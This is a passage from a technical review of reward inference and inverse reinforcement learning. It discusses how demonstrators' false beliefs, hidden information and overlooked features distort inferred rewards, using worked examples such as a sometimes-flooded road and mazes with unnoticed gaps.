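A difference in feedback between the two messages would not by itself show that beliefs caused it. Participants might read the danger message and choose cautious routes because they think the researchers want them to. Shaheen and colleagues therefore used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through a measured variable and a part that does not. Leaving out the baseline measures and other controls, it fits two equations:

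M = a·X + error

Y = b·M + c′·X + error

X is the message, M is the participant's rating of how likely Elfie is to slip, and Y is the feedback. The effect of the message on the rating is a. Among people who read the same message, b is how much more cautious the feedback is when the rating is one standard deviation higher. The indirect effect is the product ab, and the direct effect, c′, is the message's effect on the feedback that the rating does not account for. To get a confidence interval for ab, the researchers drew 20,000 random pairs of a and b from distributions that reflected the uncertainty in each, and multiplied each pair.

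| | Stable context (grass) | Slippery context (ice) |
|---|---|---|
| Message to rating (a) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Rating to feedback (b) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (ab) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% confidence interval for ab | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect (c′) | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The negative numbers mean that the safe message lowered the ratings of danger and made the feedback less cautious. The indirect and direct effects add up to a shift of about one standard deviation in each context. The danger rating accounts for about 56% of that shift on grass and 33% on ice.

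Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference in these effects between the three games, and concluded that replacing one type of feedback with another would not remove the problem. They also described the indirect effect as robust to the visual context. The evidence that the effects are the same is weaker than the evidence that an effect exists. The estimated indirect effect on grass was nearly twice the one on ice, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.641 to 0.102. That interval includes zero but also differences larger than the estimated effect on ice.

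### What the trial supports

The total effect is the best-supported result because the researchers randomly assigned the messages. They did not randomize the rating, so b is a correlation between people's beliefs and their feedback. A generally anxious participant might rate the edge as dangerous and also choose long routes, without the belief causing the choice. The baseline measures help control for such differences but may not remove them all, and any that remain would make the indirect effect look too large.

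Measurement error could have the opposite effect. A single answer on a five-point scale only roughly measures what someone believes about a whole map. If two participants both answer 4 but one expects more slips, the analysis attributes the resulting difference in feedback to c′ or to noise. Some of the direct effect may therefore come from beliefs that the rating missed. Some may also come from the wording of the messages, which opened with "Relax" and "BE CAREFUL!" and so were close to instructions. The danger message might even have made a fall seem worse as well as more likely, and so changed the participants' reward, which the experiment was meant to hold fixed. The 56%/44% and 33%/67% splits are thus much less certain than the total.

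The messages also described the ground as either completely safe or extremely slippery, and participants had no reason to doubt them. Someone who works with a real robot is more likely to be slightly wrong about its grip or braking distance, and may be unsure. Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge that everyday misconceptions may be subtler, and we cannot estimate from the trial how much of the feedback a small error would change.

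The trial also did not involve training a reward learner on the feedback, so it does not measure the error in an inferred reward. Suppose the direct route passes four tiles beside holes and the detour takes four extra steps, each costing one unit of reward. A participant who read the danger message picks the detour. If the learner assumes stable ground, the detour appears to waste four units of reward, and the learner can infer a penalty for tiles beside holes to explain the choice. Ignoring discounting, any penalty above 1 per tile makes the detour the better route. With a penalty of 1.1, a robot would still take the edge if that saved two steps per tile. With a penalty of 50, it would almost never go near an edge. The participant's choice is consistent with both penalties, so the size of the learner's error depends on its prior, its β and the other routes available. Shaheen and colleagues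 cite a severe case from Gong and Zhang (2020), whose algorithm estimates internal dynamics together with the reward. Gong and Zhang showed that ignoring false beliefs can reverse the inferred preference.

The study made little use of demonstrations, the usual evidence in inverse reinforcement learning. Participants drew routes before they read either message, and the analysis used these only as a baseline. They drew more routes at the end, but the researchers discarded those because this game always came last. Correcting a route on a map is close to drawing one, so the results probably extend to drawn demonstrations. They may not extend to steering a vehicle in real time, since in the pendulum experiments many students who drew the wrong path could still catch the ball.

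Unlike the participants, a person who watches the robot act might discover the mistake. Shaheen and colleagues point out that this will not always happen. Someone who believes the edge is dangerous may stop the robot every time it approaches, and so never see it walk past safely. The learner then receives a long, consistent record of interventions, which looks like strong evidence of a preference.

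### Beliefs about what the agent can do

A person who judges a robot's plan also has to predict what the robot will do next, which depends on both its skill and the ground. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of belief in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an agent using people's choices between pieces of its behaviour.

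One existing account of these choices, the regret-based model, assumes that people judge an action by its optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s). This is how much the agent loses by taking action a in state s instead of the best action, if it acts perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues replace perfect behaviour with the behaviour that the person expects. If π_bel is the policy that the person imagines the agent following, the relevant quantity is

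A^π_bel(s, a) = Q^π_bel(s, a) − V^π_bel(s)

Two labellers who want the same thing and agree about the terrain may still disagree about a step towards a narrow ledge. One who expects the agent to move perfectly may approve of the step because it leads to the shortest route, while one who expects the agent to stumble will object.

According to Shaheen and colleagues, the closest work to their own is by Dandekar and colleagues, who showed that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities shape the preferences they report. The trial with Elfie changed people's beliefs about the ground rather than the agent's abilities, and covered corrections and interventions as well as preferences.

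The two kinds of belief can be hard to tell apart. One labeller might expect a flawless agent on slippery ground, while another expects solid ground but a clumsy agent that steps into the hole one time in three. Both expect the same falls beside the holes, so both have reason to prefer the detour. A learner that allows for false beliefs about the ground but assumes that people expect a flawless agent would misinterpret the second labeller's feedback.

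Correcting a labeller's false belief about the ground should make the labels more useful, but a labeller's doubts about the agent may be justified. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a labeller who compares a quick path with a slower one. If an agent trained to prefer the quick path would end up on a bad trajectory, the labeller should choose the slower path. Their theory bounds the error in the trained policy by the mismatch between the labeller's beliefs and an ideal set of beliefs. In their simulations, assuming an optimal agent was often a mistake. The ideal beliefs depend on what the agent will be able to do after training, which may be hard to judge from its early attempts.

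## When the learner merges states the demonstrator tells apart

Elfie's helpers gave misleading feedback because they held false beliefs. A demonstrator with only true beliefs can mislead a learner just as badly by acting on something the learner does not record. For example, a car without a microphone may be learning from a driver who hears a siren and pulls over. The car records an unexplained stop on an empty road because it merges two states, siren and no siren, that the driver tells apart.

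### A road that sometimes floods

Suppose a person drives to work every day by one of two roads. The short road has a reward of −2 when it is dry, and the long road always has a reward of −4. When the short road floods, the person takes the long one. The learner knows these two rewards and records which road the person takes, but it has no measure of flooding, so every morning looks the same to it. If the known rewards do not explain the choices, it may add a bonus b to the long road. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the log-odds of the long road are

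log [P(long) / P(short)] = β [(−4 + b) − (−2)] = β(b − 2)

If the road floods on 20% of days, the odds of the person taking the long road are 1 to 4, and their logarithm is −1.39. With no bonus, β = 0.69 fits exactly. The learner concludes that the person often picks the worse road by mistake, although the person has made none.

If the road floods on 80% of days, the log-odds of taking the long road are +1.39. Without a bonus, the right-hand side is never positive, so no β ≥ 0 fits. A learner that holds β at 1 needs b = 3.39 to fit the choices, so it infers that the demonstrator likes the long road.

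| Days with floods | Best β with no bonus | Bonus b if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.69 (exact fit) | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0 (exact fit) | 2.00 |
| 80% | 0 (predicts 50%) | 3.39 |

In the town with many floods, the bonus does little harm, because a system that cannot detect floods should usually take the long road there anyway. But if the system moves to a town that never floods, it assigns a value of −0.61 to the long road and −2 to the short road. It therefore takes the long road every day, which the person would never do there, and loses two units of reward per trip.

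In the town with few floods, the learner has the right reward for dry days, but a system that optimises this reward takes the short road every day, even during floods. It treats the person's detours as mistakes to correct, although they happened on days when the person had information the system lacked. Copying how often the person takes each road would not solve the problem either, because a system that takes the long road on a random 20% of days still drives into a flood on 16% of days.

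The best policy for a system that cannot see floods depends on F, the reward of driving down the flooded road. In the town with few floods, the short road is worth 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × F on average, which is worse than −4 if F is below −12. But the person never drives down the flooded road, so the record shows only that F is below −4. The person would make the same choices whether a flood delayed them by ten minutes or swept the car away.

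Asking the person to compare the roads each morning would not reveal F either. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls the unseen cause of a choice "hidden context". It proves that standard preference learning averages over hidden context by Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an option to the alternatives. The person prefers the short road on 80% of days, so the learner ranks it first. But with F = −20, the short road's average reward is −5.6, which is worse than the long road's.

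### Mistakes or hidden information

Economists face the same problem when they estimate what people want from a series of choices, such as a manager's decisions about when to replace a bus engine. They call their models dynamic discrete choice models. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare these models with IRL and find nearly the same mathematics under a different interpretation. In the economists' version, the reward of an action is

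r(s, a) + ε(a)

where the person sees ε(a) before choosing but the researcher does not. The person always picks the best action, and the choice looks random only because the researcher lacks part of the state. If the hidden terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, the choice probabilities are those of the Boltzmann model with β = 1/σ. A low β can thus describe a careless person, or a careful person who sees a great deal that the researcher does not.

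The two interpretations fit the data equally well but lead to different actions. If the person on the flooded road is careless, the system should ignore the detours and always take the short road. If the person has better information, the system should find out what it is before overruling them.

IRL researchers have made a version of the economists' argument too. Early IRL methods looked for a reward under which the demonstration scored higher than every alternative by a margin. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that real demonstrations are noisy and that features inevitably miss factors the expert cared about. This objection was part of the case for probabilistic models. The randomness in these models therefore has to account for missing features as well as mistakes.

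The learner can absorb the differences between merged states without harm only if they behave like the economists' ε, which averages zero for every action and takes fresh values at each step. A flood always makes the short road worse, so its average effect is not zero, and a learner that can adjust the reward counts that average as a preference for the long road. Floods also tend to last more than a day, so their effects don't take fresh values at each step.

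### Where the weight of a missing feature goes

The same thing happens when the reward is a weighted sum of many features. Suppose the person's reward is w_k φ_k + w_m φ_m, where the learner keeps φ_k and is missing φ_m. Measure both features as deviations from their averages, and split the missing one into a part that moves with φ_k and a remainder e that is uncorrelated with it:

φ_m = δ φ_k + e

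Substituting this into the reward gives

R = (w_k + δ w_m) φ_k + w_m e

The first term is a reward the learner can express, with the wrong weight on φ_k. The second looks like randomness.

Suppose the learner knows which roads run beside a river. River roads flood on 20% of days, other roads never flood, and a flood changes the reward by −20. Then δ is 0.2, and the learner's weight on "beside a river" is too low by 4. The learner has inferred that the demonstrator dislikes rivers, so it will avoid a riverside road on high ground. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes the same effect in models that score job applicants, where the features a model has can act as proxies for a relevant one it lacks.

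This calculation would be exact if the learner could observe rewards and fit them by linear regression. In that setting, a missing feature biases the other weights only if it affects the reward and is correlated with the features the model keeps. *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (2024) gives a similar condition for models that compress people's job histories before estimating the wage gap between two groups. The compression causes no bias if none of the discarded information is related to both wages and group membership.

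IRL, however, estimates rewards from choices, and even an uncorrelated hidden feature distorts the estimate. Suppose a person with β = 2 chooses between two routes. On the features the learner sees, the first route is better by 1. A hidden feature adds 2 to that advantage on half the days and subtracts 2 on the others. The person takes the first route with probability 0.998 on the good days and 0.119 on the bad days, or 56% of the time overall. A learner that ignores the hidden feature fits these choices with β = 0.23, underestimating the person's reliability by a factor of more than eight. A later section discusses using a low β as a warning sign.

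All of this can happen even when the learner's model matches the demonstrations well. Rawat and Rust show that, with a linear reward, the likelihood is greatest when the model's expected total for each feature equals the demonstrator's total. The learner therefore adjusts its weights until the totals agree for the features it has. In the flooded road example, it only has to match the share of days on the long road, and the bonus is enough to do that.

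### Teaching risk

How badly can a learner do if it reproduces everything it can see? Haug and colleagues answer this with a quantity they call the teaching risk. For a learner that receives A^L φ(s) in place of the true features, and true reward weights w* of length 1, it is

ρ(A^L; w*) = max ⟨w*, v⟩ over all v with A^L v = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Each v is a change in the true features that the learner cannot detect, and ⟨w*, v⟩ is the resulting change in reward. The risk is the largest change in reward, per unit of change in the features, that the learner cannot detect. If A^L only deletes features, ρ is the square root of the sum of their squared weights. For example, if the weights are 0.8 on travel time and 0.6 on flooding, a learner without a flood sensor has a risk of 0.6. The risk is 0 if the learner lacks only features with zero weight, and 1 if it lacks every feature with nonzero weight.

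Write μ(π) for the expected discounted feature totals of a policy π, so that its true performance is ⟨w*, μ(π)⟩. If the learner's policy π^L matches the totals of the teacher's policy π^T to within ε in the learner's own features, the difference between their true performances is less than

ε / σ(A^L) + ρ(A^L; w*) · diam μ(Π)

Here σ(A^L) measures how much A^L can shrink a change that the learner detects (it is unrelated to the Gumbel scale above), and diam μ(Π) is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. The proof splits the difference between μ(π^T) and μ(π^L) into a part the learner can detect and a part it cannot. The learner has made the detectable part small, which gives the first term, the only one that better imitation reduces. The undetectable part may be as large as the environment allows and affects the reward by at most ρ per unit.

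The second term is usually pessimistic because it allows for the undetected difference to be as large as the difference between any two policies, even if the features in question hardly vary once the learner has matched the rest. If a missing feature always moves together with one the learner has, matching the feature it has also matches the missing one, but ρ is still positive. In tests on 20-by-20 grids, Haug and colleagues gave learners random matrices A^L and found that performance varied less as the risk fell, but was often high even when the risk was fairly large. Performance was especially likely to be high when future rewards counted nearly as much as immediate ones, because the learner then needed to find only some rewarding place, perhaps a distant one.

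The learner can still do very badly in the worst case. Haug and colleagues describe a corridor of five cells with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The teaching risk is 1 because the learner's one feature has no effect on the reward. The best policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, earning an average reward of 0.75 per step in the long run. The mirror-image policy goes left and averages −0.75, but it spends the same amount of time in the middle cell, so a learner that matches its own feature totals may choose either policy.

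In this corridor the teacher can protect the learner from the worst possible result by demonstrating a suboptimal policy. If the teacher alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the average is only 0.25, but the only other deterministic policy that looks the same to the learner averages −0.25. To choose this demonstration, the teacher must know what the learner cannot see, and a person who demonstrates the task as well as possible would not choose it.

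The teacher can also add a feature, which appends a row to A^L. This might mean installing a sensor or, if the learner is a person, pointing out something they had overlooked. In the two-weight example, a flood sensor would reduce the risk from 0.6 to 0. When the teacher can add only one feature at a time from a fixed list, Haug and colleagues propose choosing the one that reduces the teaching risk most, then letting the learner train again. On small grids with a few rewarding cells and a few obstacles, this method usually began with one of those cells. On 100 larger random grids, with 70 features to choose from, it did much better than adding features at random. It did slightly worse than simulating the learner's training with every remaining feature, but that took far longer and required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm.

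The teacher must know both w* and A^L to compute the risk. But a person who could write down w* could give it to the learner directly, so the calculation is more useful for understanding the problem than as a task for demonstrators. A person can more realistically say that flooding matters and ask whether the car can detect it.

### Merging states on purpose

A learner may also merge states that it can tell apart, to save computation. Economists do this routinely, for instance by sorting the mileage of a bus into a few bands. Abel and colleagues bounded the loss to a planner who merges states. Later, in *A Data-Driven State Aggregation Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Geng, Nassif and Manzanares (2023) studied how merging affects the inferred reward and bounded the learner's error.

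Let Π(s) be the state that represents s after merging, and let the reward have parameters θ, with true values θ*. The learner averages rewards and transitions over the states it has merged, then finds the parameters θ̃ that make the demonstrator's choices most likely. Even with unlimited data, θ̃ can differ from θ*. Geng and colleagues prove that

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ 4 ε_Q / (C_H (1 − γ))

where ε_Q is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between Q(s, a) and Q(Π(s), a) under the true reward. C_H measures how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak. Merging is therefore safe when the demonstrator values every action about equally in the merged states. A dry morning and a flooded one fail this test badly: with F = −20, the value of the short road differs by 18 between them.

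The bound suggests merging states with similar Q-values. To do this, Geng and colleagues first estimate Q from the demonstrator's choices with an existing IRL method. They then group the states and fit the reward to the groups. They tested this method on simulated bus-engine replacements, for which they knew the true reward, and compared it with the usual practice of grouping states by similar mileage and other recorded values. The table gives the mean squared error of the reward parameters.

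| Number of merged states | Grouped by Q-values | Grouped by recorded values |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.046 | 5.254 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 1.569 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

With five states, the usual practice had an error over 100 times as large. Fitting the reward without merging gave an error of 0.199, so a good grouping was more accurate than none. Merging adds bias, but it also leaves fewer quantities to estimate from limited data, and here that benefit outweighed the bias. In a separate example, Geng and colleagues added a state variable that affected neither rewards nor the other variable's transitions, and their method ignored it. They also applied the method to airlines' decisions to enter new markets. It predicted unseen decisions better than the usual grouping for most airlines, but nobody knows the airlines' true rewards, so this does not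 show that the inferred rewards were better.

Newer methods reduce the need to merge states to save computation. Chen (2025), in *Model-Adaptive Approach to Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Large State Spaces*, keeps the full set of states and speeds up the equation solver. In a model of households buying laundry detergent, this cut the time to solve the planning problem by 80% on average compared with two standard methods. Rawat and Rust describe other methods that approximate the value function with a neural network.

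None of these methods can recover a distinction that is missing from the data. Geng and colleagues' method can separate flooded mornings from dry ones only if someone has recorded the floods, and Chen's model, like Rust's 1987 original, treats whatever the researcher cannot see as independent random shocks. The same limit applies to methods that jointly infer the reward and the features a person used, since they choose among features the learner already has.

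### When more data expose the missing feature

More mornings on the same two roads would not help the learner. The share of long-road days would approach 20%, and the learner would become more confident of β = 0.69. Geng and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the amount of data in the bus-engine task. With 100 merged states, the error was 0.0013 for 1,000 recorded decisions and 0.0010 for 10,000.

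The order of the mornings can help reveal the merged states, provided that floods don't come and go at random from day to day. Suppose floods last five days on average and still cover 20% of days. After a day on the long road, the person takes it again with probability 0.8, whereas the fitted model predicts 0.2. A few months of data would make this pattern obvious, but only to a learner that checks for it, because the likelihood treats each day as a separate draw. *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics* (2025) treats this independence over time as an assumption that may be wrong, and uses Rust's model as one of its examples.

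Data from several people can reveal a hidden cause that they share. If all the commuters in town take the long road on the same mornings, their choices are unlikely to be independent mistakes. When the hidden cause is specific to one person, the learner needs to know who made each choice. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that a model that averages over the hidden context separately for each state cannot use the fact that the same annotator made several judgements.

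Changing the visible rewards provides another test. Suppose roadworks end and the reward of the long road rises from −4 to −2.5. The learner with β = 0.69 predicts that the person will now take it on 41% of days, but the person still takes it only when the short road floods, on 20% of days. This contradicts the fitted model, but a learner that is free to change b as well as β can fit the new data. It does this by lowering β towards zero and making b large and negative, which keeps their product at −1.39. The new fit is still wrong, because it describes a person who hardly cares about travel time and takes the long road one day in five for no reason.

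Data from a second town help only if the learner assumes that people in both towns want the same things. The learner sees the same two roads in both towns, so one β and one b cannot produce a long-road share of 20% in the first and 80% in the second. But a learner that allows tastes to differ between towns will attribute the difference to tastes. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identifies the reward up to a constant. That result does not help here, because the towns differ only in a variable the learner lacks.

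The most direct remedy is to record something closer to the cause of the detours. With a rain gauge, the learner would find that the person takes detours after heavy rain and might infer that they dislike driving in the rain. This inference is still wrong, but it predicts the person's behaviour better and gives an engineer a reason to check how rain affects the short road.

If no such measurement is available, the learner can still work out how much a missing feature would have to explain. Computing the bias directly requires knowing which variables are missing, so *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives bounds that depend on how strong those variables are. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also cites work on this kind of sensitivity analysis. On the flooded road, suppose the person takes the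 long road on 80% of days, has β = 1 and has no special liking for it. Such a person would take the long road by mistake on 12% of the days when the short road is open, so something unseen would have to close the short road on about 77% of all days. If that is plausible, as in a river valley during the monsoon, the learner should doubt its bonus of 3.39. If it is implausible, as in a desert town, the person may simply like the long road.

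## When the demonstrator ignores distinctions the learner makes

A flood sensor would have helped the learner on the flooded road, because the person had information that the learner lacked. A learner can also be misled by information that the person lacks. Suppose a new bridge has opened on a short road, and a commuter who has not heard about it keeps driving the long way round. A learner with an up-to-date map records the commuter passing up a shortcut every morning, and may infer that the commuter likes long drives. A learner with last year's map would not make this mistake, because the bridge is missing from its map too.

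Rane and colleagues infer both the reward and the person's construal, which is the simplified version of the task the person plans with. Banerjee and colleagues assume the reward is known and infer which kinds of object a person tends to overlook.

### Mazes with gaps that some people miss

Rane and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of Alice, who is walking through a city to get coffee. She strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, and will walk any distance to the bakery if she thinks she can reach it. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building. The building is unlocked, but Alice assumes it is locked and goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows that the building is unlocked, and assumes that Alice knows it too, will conclude that she prefers fast food.

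They turned this story into a maze task, adapted from the experiments in which Ho and colleagues found that people keep ignoring notches after they become useful. Each maze is a grid with a pink goal, a yellow goal and several 3-by-3 blocks. A walker can pass through a block's light blue squares, the notches, but not its dark blue ones. A demonstrator who notices the notches plans with the real transition function T, while one who misses them plans with a construed transition function T̃, in which every block is solid.

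The researchers simulated four demonstrators, one for each combination of a preferred goal (pink or yellow) and a construal (notches seen or unseen). Each walked through the same three mazes. In one maze, both goals can be reached without going through a notch. In the other two, blocks enclose the pink goal, so it can be reached only through a notch.

The difficult case is the demonstrator who prefers pink but does not notice notches. This demonstrator goes to pink in the open maze and yellow in the other two, so anyone who counts visits will think yellow is the favourite.

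### Inferring the reward and the construal together

Standard IRL computes P(R | ζ), the probability of a reward given the recorded routes, and assumes that the demonstrator planned with T. Rane and colleagues instead compute a probability for each pair of a reward and a construal:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

P(ζ | R, T̃) = Π_t π_{R,T̃}(a_t | s_t)

π_{R,T̃} is the policy a noisily rational planner would follow if T̃ were true. To infer what the demonstrator wants, the learner sums, for each reward R, the probabilities of all pairs (R, T̃) that contain it. Standard IRL is the special case in which the prior P(R, T̃) gives weight only to the construal T.

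Suppose we record only which goal a person reaches. A person who thinks both goals are reachable picks the preferred one with probability 0.88, as the Boltzmann model predicts when β times the difference in value is 2. A person who thinks only yellow is reachable always goes to yellow. The table gives the probability of the sequence pink, yellow, yellow for each kind of person.

| | Notches seen | Notches unseen |
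|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink | 0.88 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.013 | 0.88 × 1 × 1 = 0.88 |
| Prefers yellow | 0.12 × 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.093 | 0.12 × 1 × 1 = 0.12 |

Reward-only IRL uses only the "notches seen" column. If both preferences were equally likely beforehand, it gives pink a probability of 0.013 / (0.013 + 0.093), or 0.12. It has to treat one of the three choices as a mistake, and the visit to pink is the most probable mistake.

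A learner that also considers the other column can explain the sequence much better, because a person who prefers pink and misses the notches would produce it 88% of the time. How much the learner shifts towards that explanation depends on the prior probability it assigns to such people. The next table shows the results for different priors, first for the three mazes and then for six mazes in which the same pattern occurs twice.

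| Prior probability that notches go unseen | Probability of preferring pink, 3 mazes | Probability of preferring pink, 6 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (reward-only IRL) | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 100% | 0.88 | 0.98 |

A learner with a prior of 5% still gives the wrong answer after three mazes, but not after six. The reward-only learner instead becomes more certain with more data that the person prefers yellow. It never corrects this mistake, because no amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero.

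The learner in the bottom row cannot see notches either. It treats the two visits to yellow as forced, learns only from the open maze, and gets the best answer in the table. A more accurate model of the maze makes the inference worse if the learner assumes the demonstrator shares that model.

All the evidence for pink comes from the maze where the person had a real choice. If blocks had enclosed the pink goal in all three mazes, the person would have gone to yellow three times, and a learner with a 50% prior would give pink a probability of only 0.37. A learner that accounts for the chance that the person missed the notches can discount the visits to yellow, but it can't infer from those visits which goal the person would have chosen if they had noticed them.

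A learner can also be too ready to assume that people have missed something. With a 50% prior, it concludes that anyone who goes to pink once and yellow twice probably prefers pink, even if that person saw every notch, prefers yellow and went to pink once by mistake. If nearly everyone notices notches, this learner will misjudge the preferences of many people who knew what they were doing. Rane and colleagues give the example of people who do not apply for government financial support because they do not know they qualify. These people do not necessarily lack interest in the support, but some others who do not apply know about it and do not want it.

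The real model uses every step of a route, so it has more evidence than the calculation does. If a person walks all the way round a block when a notch offers a shorter way to the same goal, that is evidence that they missed the notch. This holds only because the two candidate rewards differ solely in which goal is worth more. If the learner also considered that the person might dislike walking through notches, that could also explain the detour.

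### The simulations and the human participants

In the difficult case, the reward-only learner of Rane and colleagues confidently inferred that yellow had the higher reward, while the joint learner inferred that pink did, although the demonstrator had reached pink only once. When the demonstrators used notches, the two learners did about equally well. A single step through a notch rules out the construal with solid blocks, after which both learners reason in the same way.

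The test favoured the joint learner because the researchers had written into it by hand the same two construals that the simulated demonstrators used. They acknowledge that a person in a real setting might overlook any of countless features, and that such a simple list would clearly be insufficient there. The simulation shows that ignoring construals can reverse an inferred preference, but it didn't test whether a learner could find the right construal without being given it.

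The researchers also asked 100 people to make the same inferences. Participants watched replays of the routes, presented as the walks of four named people. After watching one person walk through the mazes, participants answered two true-or-false questions about whether that person realised it was possible to walk through notches and whether that person preferred the pink goal to the yellow one.

| Demonstrator | Participants who inferred the right preference |
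|---|---|
| Sees notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Sees notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Misses notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Misses notches, prefers pink | 70% |

The 70% is far above chance, but the other 30% of people gave the reward-only learner's answer in the one case that distinguishes the two models.

The instructions helped participants by telling them that notches can be hard to see, that a person walking through the maze might not be paying attention to them, and that everyone picks the preferred colour if it seems accessible. The last rule meant that participants could dismiss an explanation observers would normally have to consider, that yellow was simply closer. Participants also had a practice round. The result is good evidence that most people can reason about someone else's construal when told which detail that person may have missed. It doesn't establish whether they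 would think of the missing detail themselves, which may be harder in daily life.

To compare people with the two learners, Rane and colleagues coded each answer as 1 or −1 and averaged the answers for each demonstrator, so that 70% correct becomes a score of 0.40. The scores had a correlation of 0.970 with the joint learner's inferences and 0.757 with the reward-only learner's. Each correlation is based on only four points. The usual approximation, which is rough for so few points, gives a 95% interval of about 0.13 to nearly 1 for the joint learner and about −0.75 to 0.99 for the reward-only learner. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about which model is closer to human reasoning. The answers in the difficult case are more informative, because the models disagree there and most participants agreed with the joint learner.

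### What the bound on the loss allows

Rane and colleagues also argue in general terms that ignoring construals is dangerous. They rely on the bound from the first section of this reference:

γ · |R|max · d / (1 − γ)²

Here d is the total error in the transition probabilities at the state and action where that error is largest. For a walker who misses a notch, d is 2, its maximum. The walker is certain of staying put but would certainly move, so two probabilities are each wrong by 1. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound allows a loss of 180. As in the ice example, this is far more than 20, the most that any two policies can differ in value.

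At this discount factor, the bound is below 20 only if d is less than about 0.22, which means that no action's outcome may be wrong by more than about 11 percentage points of probability. The bound also depends on the worst error anywhere in the task, so a missed notch in a corner that nobody has any reason to visit raises it to 180, just as the missed notch in front of the bakery does. The bound limits how large the harm can be, but it is not evidence that there is any harm.

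The bound comes from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which studies a different kind of mismatch. The expert has correct beliefs but acts in a world whose dynamics differ from the learner's, such as a driver demonstrating on a car with different technical characteristics. The learner uses maximum causal entropy IRL, which searches for the most random policy that spends the same share of time in each state as the expert did.

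They describe a task in which matching the expert's behavior lowers the learner's reward. From the starting state, action a₁ leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and action a₂ leads to a bad state, which gives −1 at every step. In the learner's world a₁ always works, but in the expert's world it fails with probability ε and leads to the bad state instead. The expert always picks a₁ but still ends up in the bad state a fraction ε of the time. The learner tries to match that fraction, which it can only do in its own world by picking a₂ with probability ε.

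The loss in this example is γ · d / (1 − γ), where d = 2ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, it is 18, close to the largest loss possible. The example confirms that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but the loss here is a tenth of the bound, which Viano and colleagues call tight. With γ = 0.99, it would be a hundredth of the bound.

Rane and colleagues substitute the demonstrator's construal for the expert's world, without proving this case separately. This substitution changes the example. Suppose a person acts in a world where a₁ always works, but believes that it fails with probability ε. As long as ε is below 1, a₁ still looks better, so the person picks it and always reaches the good state. The learner copies this choice and loses nothing, although d is the same as before.

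Alice's false belief causes a loss because the open door lies on the way to something she wants. Suppose the two goals are equally far away, and that once a person reaches a goal, pink gives a reward of 1 at every later step and yellow gives 0.6. A learner that copies the demonstrator by going to yellow then loses at most 4. The loss depends on how much better the missed route is, and the formula does not include that difference.

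The bound also doesn't cover new tasks, where the damage may be more serious. It compares policies only on the task where the demonstration took place, and there the learner at worst repeats the person's own choice. In a new maze where both goals are clearly visible, Alice would go to the pink one. A system that had inferred a preference for yellow would take her to the yellow one, which is worse than leaving her alone.

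Viano and colleagues propose a learner that guards against a mismatch without identifying it. During training, an imaginary opponent takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst possible move. In their example, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.9, the opponent accounts for the tenth of the time that the expert spent in the bad state, so the learner no longer has to reproduce that time through its own choices. It always picks a₁, and the loss disappears. In grid tests, standard IRL got worse as the expert's world became noisier. The robust learner held up much better, though it sometimes did slightly worse when the mismatch was small.

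Choosing α well requires a rough estimate of the mismatch, d. For a missed notch, d is 2, so the example's formula, α = 1 − d/2, gives α = 0 and the opponent has complete control. An opponent that interferes at random is a reasonable model of a slippery floor, but a poor model of a person who has overlooked one door and is right about everything else.

### Inferring what a driver tends to overlook

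A learner that watches one person for a long time could learn what this person habitually misses, and so choose a better prior than 5% or 50%. Banerjee and colleagues call the problem of estimating such habits from behaviour attention-aware inverse planning. Their model of the driver is the one described earlier, in which a bias term H_λ raises or lowers the appeal of each construal. In their small driving world this term is a weighted count of the objects in the construal C:

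H_λ(s, C) = λ_ice · n_ice(C) + λ_cone · n_cone(C) + λ_parked · n_parked(C)

Each weight changes how much representing an object must raise the driver's expected reward to be worthwhile. For a patch of ice, the increase must exceed 1 without a bias, 11 with λ_ice = −10, and 101 with λ_ice = −100.

Suppose one patch of ice lies between two traffic cones and another has a parked car on one side. A car on ice slips with probability 0.4, and we assume it is equally likely to slip left or right. On the patch between the cones, a driver unaware of the ice loses 10 with probability 0.4, or 4 on average. On the other patch, the car hits the parked car with probability 0.2. The driver then loses 100 and misses the 100 for reaching the goal, a total loss of about 200, so the average loss is about 40. If we ignore the small loss from steering round the ice, the choices are as follows.

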